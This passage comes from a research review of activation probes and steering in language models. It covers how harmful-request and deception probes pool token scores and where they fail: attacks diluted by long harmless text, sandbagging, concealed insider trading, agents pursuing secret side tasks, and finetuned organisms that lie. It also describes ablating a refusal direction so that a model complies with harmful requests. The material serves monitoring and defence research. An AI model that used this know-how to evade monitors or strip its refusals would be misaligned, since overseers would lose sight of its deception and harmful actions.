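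The benefit of taking a maximum also depends on how the probe was trained. When the researchers trained an attention probe and switched to MultiMax only for scoring, it missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. Training that never penalises a probe's highest score on harmless texts does little to keep that score low. Training with the maximum did not always prevent false positives either, since a MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. Results for this family of probes varied widely between training runs, so an unlucky run may partly explain that figure.

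Training on long prompts solved the problem for the attention probe but raised the cost of training 22-fold. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out. A developer who retrains a probe often may prefer a pooling rule that works on long texts after training only on short ones.

The published rates combine the three places where the request appeared, so they cannot show whether a probe misses requests at the end more often than those at the start. That would be a separate kind of position dependence. Reordering a fixed set of scores does not change their final mean, but the scores may change with position because a token near the end can attend to hundreds of thousands of earlier ones.

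### Failures that pooling did not fix

Kramár and colleagues also tested three kinds of attack in which length is not the main difficulty. In multi-turn attacks, the harmful aim emerges over several messages. The jailbreaks apply known tricks to short attacks. For the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each request into a narrative, and the researchers checked that the model's answer was still harmful.

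| Probe | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 4.92% |
| Moving average (linear) | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 75.41% |
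| MultiMax | 30.50% | 5.17% | 44.78% | 3.28% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 11.48% |

The moving average missed the fewest multi-turn and rewritten attacks, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The other probes missed at least a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and a third of the rewritten ones. The training set held only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may explain some of those misses. The rewritten attacks were also hard for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the text directly and missed 20.65% of them. A pooling rule only combines token scores, so it cannot detect an attack that produces no high score at any token.

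How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does next. Both research groups also tested cascades, in which a probe that needs little compute screens every prompt and passes some of them to a stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that using a moving-average probe as the first stage cut the compute needed for classification more than tenfold without significantly harming accuracy. A false alarm by the probe leads to one extra check, but an attack that the probe scores as clearly safe never reaches the second stage. Cascades therefore favour rules that rarely miss attacks, even if their false-alarm rate would be too high for a detector that blocks users directly. An attacker who knows this will target the probe, and neither study shows that the first stage would withstand such an attack.

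### When averages work better

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found nearly the opposite ranking. Their probes on Llama 3.3 70B detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as a medical emergency or a large financial decision. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, while the last token did consistently poorly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens generally did worse than those three.

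McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, because context determines how serious a phrase is. On one medical dataset, the two maximum-based rules performed nearly as well as the others, perhaps because a few specific words determine the stakes there.

The mean works if the evidence grows with the text. If a third of the tokens score +5 and the rest −1, the mean is +1 at any length. Someone who describes a medical emergency for 4,000 tokens keeps supplying evidence, whereas in the Gemini test the request stayed the same size while the code around it grew. The texts in this study had at most 4,000 tokens, but their length alone doesn't explain why the mean succeeded. With the scores from the earlier illustration, a 20-token request in a 4,000-token text would give a mean of −0.97, almost as low as in a million tokens.

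This account fits both studies, but neither tests it directly, because they also differ in model, task and training data. A direct test would hold the task fixed and vary text length and the share of relevant tokens separately.

McKenzie and colleagues found a small case of dilution in their own probe. Its score dropped when a request for instructions on harassing people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. The probe also wrongly classed a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". In another request, "jammer" had a high harm value, but "research" and "purposes" had larger attention weights, so the probe classed the request as low-stakes. Attention pooling can therefore miss harm in a short text if an innocent-sounding justification gets most of the weight.

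Nor is the mean always the best choice for short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audits probes that check whether exchanges comply with rules in 20 domains. No text had more than 512 tokens, and reading the last token gave the highest average AUROC among the pooling rules:

| Pooling rule | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over response tokens | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
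| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Leaving the prompt out of the average recovered most of the loss. The prompt tokens probably carry little information about whether the response complies, so including them dilutes the signal even when the text is only a few hundred tokens long. The last token also worked well here, although it did badly in the high-stakes study. A developer can't choose a pooling rule from text length alone.

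### Requiring sustained evidence

A rule that responds to one very high score can flag a harmless question because of a single word, since questions about biology or chemistry often contain the same terms as requests for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reduces the influence of single tokens by averaging scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens before training on them. It also gives windows with higher scores more weight in the loss. Only the exchange as a whole has a label, so an equally weighted loss would push scores up on the harmless parts of a harmful exchange. Smoothing and weighting together worked better than either alone.

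He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that this weighting still lets a few windows dominate. Their method averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so that a high score should need support from several places. It also adds a penalty for harmless exchanges whose window scores vary too much:

*L* = *L*(top eight windows) + *λ* · (1 − *y*) · Var(window scores)

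The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, so the penalty applies only to harmless exchanges. Windows with higher scores count more in the variance. He and colleagues don't penalise variation in harmful exchanges because harm can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up. When they applied the penalty to all exchanges, performance fell.

The average log-space AUROC on two sets of biological conversations shows how much each change contributed:

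| Training objective | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 56.50% | 55.23% | 73.20% |
| Weighted windows, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 65.35% | 60.87% | 70.53% |
| Top eight windows | 78.83% | 77.72% | 82.87% |
| Top eight windows and variance penalty | 82.15% | 80.47% | 84.62% |

He and colleagues report that, at a 1% false-positive rate, their method increases the share of harmful exchanges detected by 35.55% over strong baselines that also score text as it arrives. This figure is probably in percentage points, because their reported 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%.

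Most of the improvement comes from the top-eight rule, but why it helps is less clear than the paper suggests. A window ends at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One extreme token raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it by the same amount, and the top eight can all come from that group. If one token scored +50 and the rest scored −1, the top eight windows would each average about +2.2. A high final score can therefore come from a single token. Averaging within each window dampens a single spike, and the variance penalty discourages spikes in harmless texts, but choosing eight overlapping windows adds no further protection against an isolated spike.

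The top-eight rule also applies only during training. In use, the probe smooths the window scores with a moving average, and an exchange counts as detected if its highest smoothed score reaches the threshold. He and colleagues set *α* to 0.1, which puts half the weight on roughly the latest seven tokens, and every larger value they tried did worse. Because detection still depends on the highest score, false alarms can accumulate in very long texts. The biological and chemical exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about prompts of a million tokens.

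The rolling attention probe in the table is a version that He and colleagues built from the Gemini design. On Llama, it scored 93.41% on a test that contrasts attacks with ordinary chat, close to the 96.00% of their own method. When the harmful and harmless conversations were all about biology, it scored 19.58% and their method scored 68.29%. This second test is harder because a probe can't use the subject to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. A pooling rule can therefore score well with one set of harmless texts and poorly with another.

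Their method helped much less on the datasets from the high-stakes study, where it improved on the weighted-window baseline by 0.3 to 1.1 points. He and colleagues offer two reasons: the texts average only about 300 tokens, which leaves less room for sustained evidence, and their labels use looser definitions. The first reason fits the idea that the best rule depends on length and spread, but the experiment can't separate the effects of length and labelling.

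The method still fails on long, harmless conversations full of technical terms. It also misclassified questions about strategy in *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, as harmful requests. Here many tokens support the wrong classification, so requiring more evidence wouldn't help. He and colleagues also warn that attackers could weaken a request's signal by surrounding it with harmless text, which their tests did not include.

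### Transforming tokens before pooling

The ranking of the mean and the maximum also depends on what the developer pools. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, studied this while detecting hallucinations, which are false statements in a model's response. Their detector first converts each activation into a set of learned features with a small network. It then takes the maximum of each feature over all tokens and combines the results:

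*u*ᵢ = ReLU(*W*·*x*ᵢ), *v*ⱼ = maxᵢ (*u*ᵢ)ⱼ, score = *w*·*v*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As in MultiMax, different features can come from different tokens. The researchers compared this order of steps with one that pools the raw activations first and applies the network afterwards, using three models and four question-answering datasets:

| Order of steps | Settings in which the maximum beat the mean |
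|---|---|
| Pool, then transform | 3 of 12 |
| Transform, then pool | 12 of 12 |

For Llama 3.3 70B on the TriviaQA questions, transforming first raised the AUROC of maximum pooling from 0.880 to 0.937. The AUROC of mean pooling barely changed, going from 0.913 to 0.911.

A small example suggests why. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the useful feature is the first number minus the second. If the network computes the feature at each token, the values are 3 and −3, and the maximum is 3. If the detector first takes the maximum of each number across the tokens, it gets (3, 3), which occurred at neither token, and the feature becomes 0. The mean gives 0 in either order because subtraction is linear. With a mean, the order matters only because of the nonlinear part of the network.

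This helps explain why maxima could work in the Gemini probes, which transform each activation before pooling. It doesn't explain why the maximum did poorly in the high-stakes study, because that probe also scored each token before taking the maximum and so did not mix raw numbers from different tokens. The spread of the evidence remains a better explanation there.

Fujikawa and Sato also show that dilution can affect training as well as scoring. Suppose only *s* of a text's *T* tokens carry evidence for a feature and the others contribute exactly nothing. For texts that contain a hallucination, the squared size of the training gradient is then larger under maximum pooling than under mean pooling, by a factor that grows at least as fast as (*T*/*s*)². With 20 informative tokens in 1,000, this bound is 2,500, up to a constant factor. However, real tokens never contribute exactly nothing, and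 a larger gradient doesn't guarantee a better detector.

In longer answers, the maximum again beat the mean for all three models, but its lead did not always grow with length. When the researchers raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points for Mistral Nemo but shrank from 1.3 to 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts and the share of false answers also changed with the limit, and at 1,024 tokens there were only 35 hallucinated responses from Llama 3.3 70B for training. These results favour the maximum for finding errors in long answers, but they can't show how much of its lead is due to length.

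## Choosing which tokens of a response a deception probe scores

A deception probe is meant to detect when a model believes its statement is false or intends to mislead, rather than when it is simply mistaken. The evidence can appear almost anywhere in a response. A lie may be a single word, such as a wrong date, or span a whole reply, as when a trading agent invents a legitimate-sounding reason for an illegal trade. A lie may even have the same wording as an honest answer, since "I don't know" is a lie only if the model does know.

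### The standard probe

Much later work starts from the probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues describe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on Llama 3.3 70B with pairs of conversations. The system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one conversation and a deceptive person in the other. Both conversations contain the same assistant reply, a factual statement that the researchers inserted. The probe can therefore tell the two conversations apart only by the instruction's effect on the activations.

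The researchers also kept the end of each fact out of training. After "The blue whale is the", for example, the model could still write either "largest" or "smallest". According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), this keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true, so it has to rely on the model's intent. Accounts differ on which tokens were used. That paper and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describe training on every token of the reply except the last five. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes cutting the last five words and then training on the last five tokens of what remains.

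In use, the probe scores every token of the response except any written reasoning, and averages the scores. It was trained on tokens that come before a claim is complete, but it also scores tokens during and after a claim. It still did well on responses in which Llama concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests (sandbagging), with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

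Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), lists common failures. In one, the token scores look reasonable but their mean is wrong. This can happen when a lie is short and the honest tokens around it lower the mean. The probe also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception, but far less on chat unrelated to deception. Apollo Research takes this as a sign that the probe may partly detect text about deception.

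Cooney and colleagues replicated the probe and found a separate problem with the detection rate. The probe judges a response by its mean token score, but the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary chats. With a threshold set on response means, the share of deceptive responses caught fell to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

The increase in the threshold is surprising, because mean scores usually vary less than single-token scores, which should have made the corrected threshold lower. Short responses are one possible explanation. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have three tokens each, all scoring 4 in one response and 5 in the other. Only 6 of the 19,606 tokens score above 0, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 0. But the two short responses have means of 4 and 5, so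 a threshold that flags exactly 1% of the responses must lie between 4 and 5.

### Averaging the whole response or the last four tokens

A 2026 experiment on small models tested how much a probe's results depend on which tokens are averaged. The experimenter had trained probes on role-play dialogues and tested them on sandbagging responses. In five models the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes tended to give honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones. The role-play replies were free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses were multiple-choice answers in a fixed layout with tags. An average over the whole response might have reflected this difference in format.

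To find out, the experimenter took 912 sandbagging responses and replaced each with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer. One probe averaged all the response tokens and another averaged the last four. The final test used Llama 3.2 3B, which had played no part in choosing the four-token window:

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
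| All response tokens | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised AUROC under one rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). After the experimenter fixed an error in how the training conversations were put together, the difference was still 0.395.

This is good evidence that the result depends on pooling, but it doesn't isolate the effect of position. The fixed sentence replaces the original reasoning, including the part behind the "deceptive" label, so the new text may not express any deception. The experimenter also fitted a separate probe for each rule, so the two rows differ in the learned direction as well as in the tokens scored.

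The data also contained a shortcut, because a question's source dataset alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite changes did appear within each dataset, but one dataset had only 21 deceptive examples and another had only 29 honest ones. The small models also did not write any of these responses. They processed text from another source, so their activations may not contain any intention to deceive.

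A cleaner test would keep the text and the probe fixed and change only which tokens count towards the score. Moving the answer to different places within the fixed sentence would also help, because the experiment always put it near the end.

### Words that give the behaviour away

A probe may score well because the text around a lie makes the deception explicit. For example, a system prompt might tell the model to underperform, or the model might write in its reasoning that it plans to. Scoring only the response doesn't fully solve this, because attention lets response tokens carry information from everything before them, an effect that the standard probe's training depends on.

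*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) depend on text that reveals the behaviour. Filtering out that text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately finetuned to show a behaviour for study. These showed the behaviour without putting it into words. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 on the bias organism, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and 0.51 on the sandbagging organism, compared with 0.89.

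The organisms rule out telltale text, but they may not be lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model finetuned to say something false may have learned it as a reflex or come to believe it, in which case a probe that finds no lie is right. They trained 13 organisms whose written reasoning shows that they believe what they deny. The standard probe also did badly on these, with a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.52, down from 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for. Answers mislabelled as lies therefore can't explain the whole drop.

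The wording of a response can also reveal that it is a lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Almost all the lies are denials and most of the honest answers are not, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge separates the lies from the honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations.

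The researchers then compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." They averaged activations over the response tokens and scored them along several directions. Three directions, each based on the difference between deceptive and honest characters in role-play, reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72. These scores were within the range of random directions, the best 2.5% of which reached at least 0.733 on the same replies. Another direction, based on the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial, reached 0.793.

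The tokens of a denial can therefore contain some evidence of whether it is true, even when its wording is fixed. The lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so differences in topic may explain part of this result. The knowledge direction did better on Mistral, at 0.840, but no better than random directions on Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies.

### How much the choice of tokens matters

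Natarajan and colleagues found that token choice has very little effect. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of four design choices, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Design choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of honest and deceptive system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
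| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The training method helps explain this. The instruction to be honest or deceptive comes before the reply, so every later token can carry a trace of it, and the choice of tokens makes little difference. This reasoning does not apply to a lie that depends on a single word near the end of a response.

These percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They wrote 57 new pairs of prompts, on subjects from overt lies to jokes, but tried only five token rules: the first five tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat template tokens alone. They did not try taking a maximum, using learned weights or scoring only the final token. A rule can also have an average effect near zero because it helps on one kind of response and hurts on another,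 and the opposite changes in the sandbagging experiment make this a real possibility.

On a single dataset, either the training prompts or the token rule can make a large difference. A better-matched prompt raised the AUROC on lies told under pressure from 0.374 to 0.697. In the sandbagging experiment, switching from the whole response to the last four tokens raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.577, although this also involved fitting a new probe. A developer should probably get the training prompts right first, but the 0.6% figure doesn't justify leaving the token rule untested.

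Other studies disagree about the best rule. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They used only the final token because combining tokens made their probes worse. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the final token, the mean and learned attention weights for three behaviours in one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

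The deception probes were trained on the standard pairs and tested on two other datasets. Logistic regression on the mean over tokens did best, with an AUROC of 0.722, while the same method on the last token scored 0.571. The mean also did best for high-stakes conversations (0.774, compared with about 0.69 for the last token). For sycophancy, the order reversed. The last token reached 0.879 with a simple difference of averages, and the two probes that used the mean over tokens came last.

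Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal to the data. Their sycophancy replies follow a template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and only the final word shows whether the model has agreed with the user's false claim. Averaging across tokens dilutes the signal from that word with words that all the replies share. Attention weighting did nearly as well as using the last token, since the probe could learn which tokens to weight most. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the answer. The probes may still partly detect that the reply repeats the user's words, as Bajwa and Poesio didn't separately test whether the probes could distinguish sycophantic agreement from honest agreement.

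The deception data may also have put the last token at a disadvantage. The training replies break off mid-sentence, before the model has made its claim, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The test replies are complete, so their last token comes after the claim. This difference could be why the score for logistic regression on the last token fell from 0.996 on held-out training facts to 0.571 on new data.

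### Labelling the false words

A probe can learn to locate a lie within a response if its training labels mark the false words. In a small experiment on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a researcher had Claude 3.5 Haiku mark the words that made each of about 100 answers false, then trained a probe to score those tokens as 1 and all others as 0. On unseen answers of the same kind, the probe mostly gave high scores to the false words and low scores elsewhere.

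It also classified whole statements better than a probe trained on averaged activations, although the two used different splits of the data. Giving every token the label of its whole statement worked badly. The early tokens of a false answer contain no sign of the later error, whereas in the standard pairs the instruction affects every token.

Token labels assume that a lie has a specific location and that someone who knows the truth can mark it. An omission has no false word to mark. Even a plain falsehood may not be detectable at the word a labeller would choose. In "Eleven players make up a basketball team", the wrong word is "Eleven", but the sentence doesn't become false until "basketball". Under causal attention, the activation at "Eleven" can reveal the error only if the model has already planned the rest of the sentence, which it can't have done when reading someone else's text. The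 probe also failed to transfer immediately to statements in another format, and it detects falsehood rather than deception. Training it on lies that the model wrote itself would be a better test.

### Asking a question afterwards

Another remedy is to score tokens that come after the response. The developer adds a question such as "Did you lie?" and applies the probe at the answer, which has the same structural position whatever the response's length or format. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this with the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" already filled in. According to Apollo Research, this probe separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly.

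Cooney and colleagues asked the model whether it had lied and trained a probe on its "yes" or "no". Their training data included models that lied and then either confessed or denied it. They discarded false confessions by honest models, so every "yes" in training followed a lie, and the probe could partly rely on the word itself. But changing the question to ask whether the model had been honest or truthful lowered the median balanced accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.79.

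On the 13 organisms that hold the belief they deny, the follow-up probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 and the standard probe 0.52, though both had a median AUROC of 0.75. The follow-up probe was no better at ranking lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat worked better for it. A fixed slot may make scores more comparable across responses, though Cooney and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

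Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, fill in both answers and compare them. If admitting misbehaviour means answering "Yes", the score is:

contrast = score("No") − score("Yes")

The probe detects statements that the model takes to be false, so after misbehaviour the denial should score higher than the admission. If alarming subject matter raises both scores by 0.3, the difference between them stays the same. The researchers trained their probes on about 153,000 conversations from a new dataset, most of which end in a follow-up question. The simpler probes read the last token of the answer, and the larger ones read the whole question and answer.

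They tested the method on agents that carry out computer tasks, and instructed some of the agents to pursue a secret side task. After every action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best text monitors, which saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt, had 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than the text monitor did. The researchers set the thresholds for that false-positive rate on the test data, so the probes and monitors may detect fewer side-task steps in use.

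Telltale text could have helped the probe here, because the agent received the secret instruction but the text monitor did not. The scoring limited this advantage by counting steps before the agent began its side task as harmless, even though the agent had already received the instruction. A probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

A shared slot lets a probe compare responses with different layouts, but the result then depends on the question. Changing the question moved AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. The longer agent tasks needed a question that named a "hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused false alarms, so a developer has to know roughly what kind of deception to ask about.

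The method also assumes that the model still recognises the lie when it answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, to deny this when asked, and to behave normally with free users. For business customers, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, its AUROC fell to 0.75 and it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may, in a sense, believe that it has no such goal. On another model, which deliberately fails at maths, the probe's AUROC was 0.63, or 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the model's behaviour.

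The question itself may account for much of the probes' performance. Across the eight organisms in the study, the model's relative preference for admitting or denying gave a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the most complex probe's 0.908. A high score at the added tokens, as at a re-inserted assistant header, doesn't establish that the model represented its statement as false while writing it.

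### Following scores through written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives a probe many more tokens to score. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) run a probe at every token and study the resulting curve, which they call a probe trajectory. At each token, the probe uses the highest value each of its internal features has reached so far. A second classifier uses a summary of the curve, including its average, trend, fluctuations and peak location, to predict whether the final answer will be harmful or, for maths problems, wrong.

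Scoring a single token of the reasoning was unreliable. For harmful answers, the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.720 across seven models and four kinds of training data, compared with 0.913 for the mean over tokens and 0.925 for the maximum. Single-token scores changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The result for the mean has changed between versions of the work. The conference abstract of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, which covers four models, reports that averaging performs close to random, but the seven-model results don't support a strong preference for the maximum.

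The curves helped most where the ordinary probe was weak. Adding the curve's features raised AUROC by an average of 21.7 points in the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data where the ordinary probe scored below 0.70. The researchers didn't test deception. The nearest case they tested is a response whose written reasoning looks safe although the answer is harmful, or the reverse. The ordinary probe and the curve each caught about 40% of these responses at a 5% false-positive rate, with no significant difference.

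Using the score curve relies on its shape meaning the same thing in new tasks, and the evidence for this is mixed. The ten most useful features for detecting harm were mostly about where the score settles, while the ten most useful for detecting maths errors were mostly about how much it fluctuates, and no feature was in both sets. The location of the peak is also a token position, so if deceptive examples contain longer reasoning than honest ones, a classifier could learn the length instead of the deception.

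Al Zami and colleagues used their main role-play direction to score eight datasets from a lie-detection competition. Including the reasoning tokens raised the average AUROC from 0.705 to 0.799. But models trained to lie sometimes write in their reasoning that they are about to lie, which a text monitor could also detect. Repeating the comparison without those passages would show how much of the gain comes from evidence that isn't already in the text.

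## Choosing where to build and where to apply a steering vector

A probe only reads activations, so a badly chosen token makes its score wrong without changing the model's behaviour, whereas steering does change the behaviour. Researchers build a steering vector from the activations at one token, called the extraction position, and add it at one or more tokens, called the injection position. Papers often report the two positions as a single setting, and an experiment that changes both together can't show which one mattered.

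The positions need not match. In one experiment, *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built vectors at the last token of an answer option and added them at the label "Answer:" and the tokens after it. With *h*ₜ for the activation at token *t* in one layer, the intervention is:

new *h*ₜ = *h*ₜ + *m*ₜ · *α* · *v*

Here *v* is the steering vector, *α* is its strength, and *m*ₜ is 1 if token *t* is steered and 0 if not. In the 22-token conversation about the moon and the sun, the prompt ends at token 18. Steering only the last prompt token sets *m*₁₈ to 1 and every other *m* to 0. The extraction position affects only *v*, and the injection position affects only *m*.

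### How a steered token affects later ones

Suppose a researcher adds the vector at token 18 in layer 12. The activations at tokens 1 to 17 don't change, because causal attention passes information only forwards. At token 18, the later layers process a changed activation, which can change the first word of the reply. Attention in those layers then carries the change to the reply's tokens.

An attention head multiplies each activation by a matrix *W* to get its value vector. If token 20 gives token 18 a share *A* of its attention, it receives roughly this much extra from that head:

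*A* · *α* · *W*·*v*

The shares add up to 1, so a token that places 10% of its attention on the steered token receives a tenth of what it would receive if every token it attended to carried the vector. The estimate is rough because the vector also alters the key at token 18, which changes the share *A*, and because models rescale activations before each attention step.

Steering can also affect later tokens through the generated text. If it makes the model write "Sorry" instead of "Sure", every later token follows that opening, which makes a refusal more likely even if nothing of the vector remains in the activations.

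### Selecting a refusal direction

To choose among their candidate refusal directions, one for each layer and post-instruction token, Arditi and colleagues tested each by adding it and by removing it. To remove a direction *r* of length 1, they subtracted the part of each activation that lies along it:

new *x* = *x* − (*r*·*x*) · *r*

They added the chosen direction in one layer but removed it in every layer, at all tokens in both cases.

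*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) reports that the selection used three measures. Removing the direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should barely change the first token of replies to harmless requests. The chosen direction scored best on the first measure among the candidates that passed set thresholds on the other two. The test for refusal was the probability of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" or "As".

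Siu and colleagues object that opening tokens are a poor guide. "I can do that!" begins like a refusal, and "Here's why I cannot help" does not. They take candidates from the last five post-instruction tokens, which gives 160 for a model with 32 layers, and compare activations instead of words. Let *a* and *b* be the average activations at the first output token for harmless and harmful prompts. Let *a*₊ be the harmless average after adding a candidate, and *b*₋ the harmful average after removing it. The candidate's score is:

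score = cos(*a*₊, *b*) + cos(*a*, *b*₋)

A good candidate direction makes the model's internal representations of harmless prompts resemble those of harmful prompts, and vice versa. The score uses only the 10% of layers where the two groups differ most. The selected directions steered about as well as those from earlier methods. Siu and colleagues also point out that the rule for selecting a direction is independent of the rule for applying it, so researchers can combine any selection rule with any application rule.

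Both procedures test the candidate extraction positions and choose the one where averaging gives the most useful vector. The model may compute whether to refuse at a different position. With 160 candidates and a few dozen validation prompts of each kind, the chosen candidate may also have won partly by chance. Arditi and colleagues addressed this by measuring the final effect on separate prompts.

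Selection also affects what the direction can be said to mean, which is a bigger problem than luck. A rule that rewards "I" and "As" will favour directions that produce the words of a refusal, whether or not they represent a decision to refuse. That fits the reply inversion test, where adding the refusal direction turned a correct "Certainly" into "No". *COSMIC* selects directions without using output words, but a direction that represented harm instead of refusal could still score well.

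### Directions from tokens before the prompt

Neither team took candidates from the template tokens before the user's message. Such candidates would be useless in a causal model, because those tokens can't attend to the request. If the template and system message stay fixed, their activations are identical for every request, so the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones is exactly zero.

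Masked diffusion models start with a reply made of mask tokens and fill them in over several steps. Every token can attend to every other, including later ones, so the user header can hold information about a request that comes after it. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) tested template tokens on both sides of the request in three such models. They removed each candidate direction during generation and measured how unsafe the replies became.

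In all three diffusion models, the best candidate direction came from a token after the request, as is usual in causal models. But directions from some tokens before the request had similarly strong effects. The architecture determines which tokens can carry the direction, and training presumably determines which of those carry it well. Steering had the most influence on these models in the early denoising steps. A direction extracted from one of them didn't reliably steer Llama 3 8B, which is causal.

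Shnaidman and colleagues removed the selected direction at all tokens, so their finding about early tokens is about extracting the direction. It doesn't show whether intervening only at those tokens would be enough.

### Vectors that follow the answer letter

Code can miss the token position that a paper specifies. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that extraction at fixed indices often captured padding tokens, which fill short prompts up to a common length, or the end-of-text token. The fix was to find the closing parenthesis of the selected answer, as in "(A)", separately for each model.

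That slot is well defined, but it comes immediately after an answer letter, so its activation can contain the letter as well as the judgement behind it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviour in a setting and labels it taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors at the last token before the answer, always with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A vector meant to push the model from "taboo" to "expected" therefore also pushes it from A to C, and the two effects can't be distinguished under the original lettering.

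The researchers therefore froze the vectors and gave the letters new meanings. The table shows the average change in the gap between the log-likelihoods of two answers, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length:

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended judgement |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as at extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
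| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

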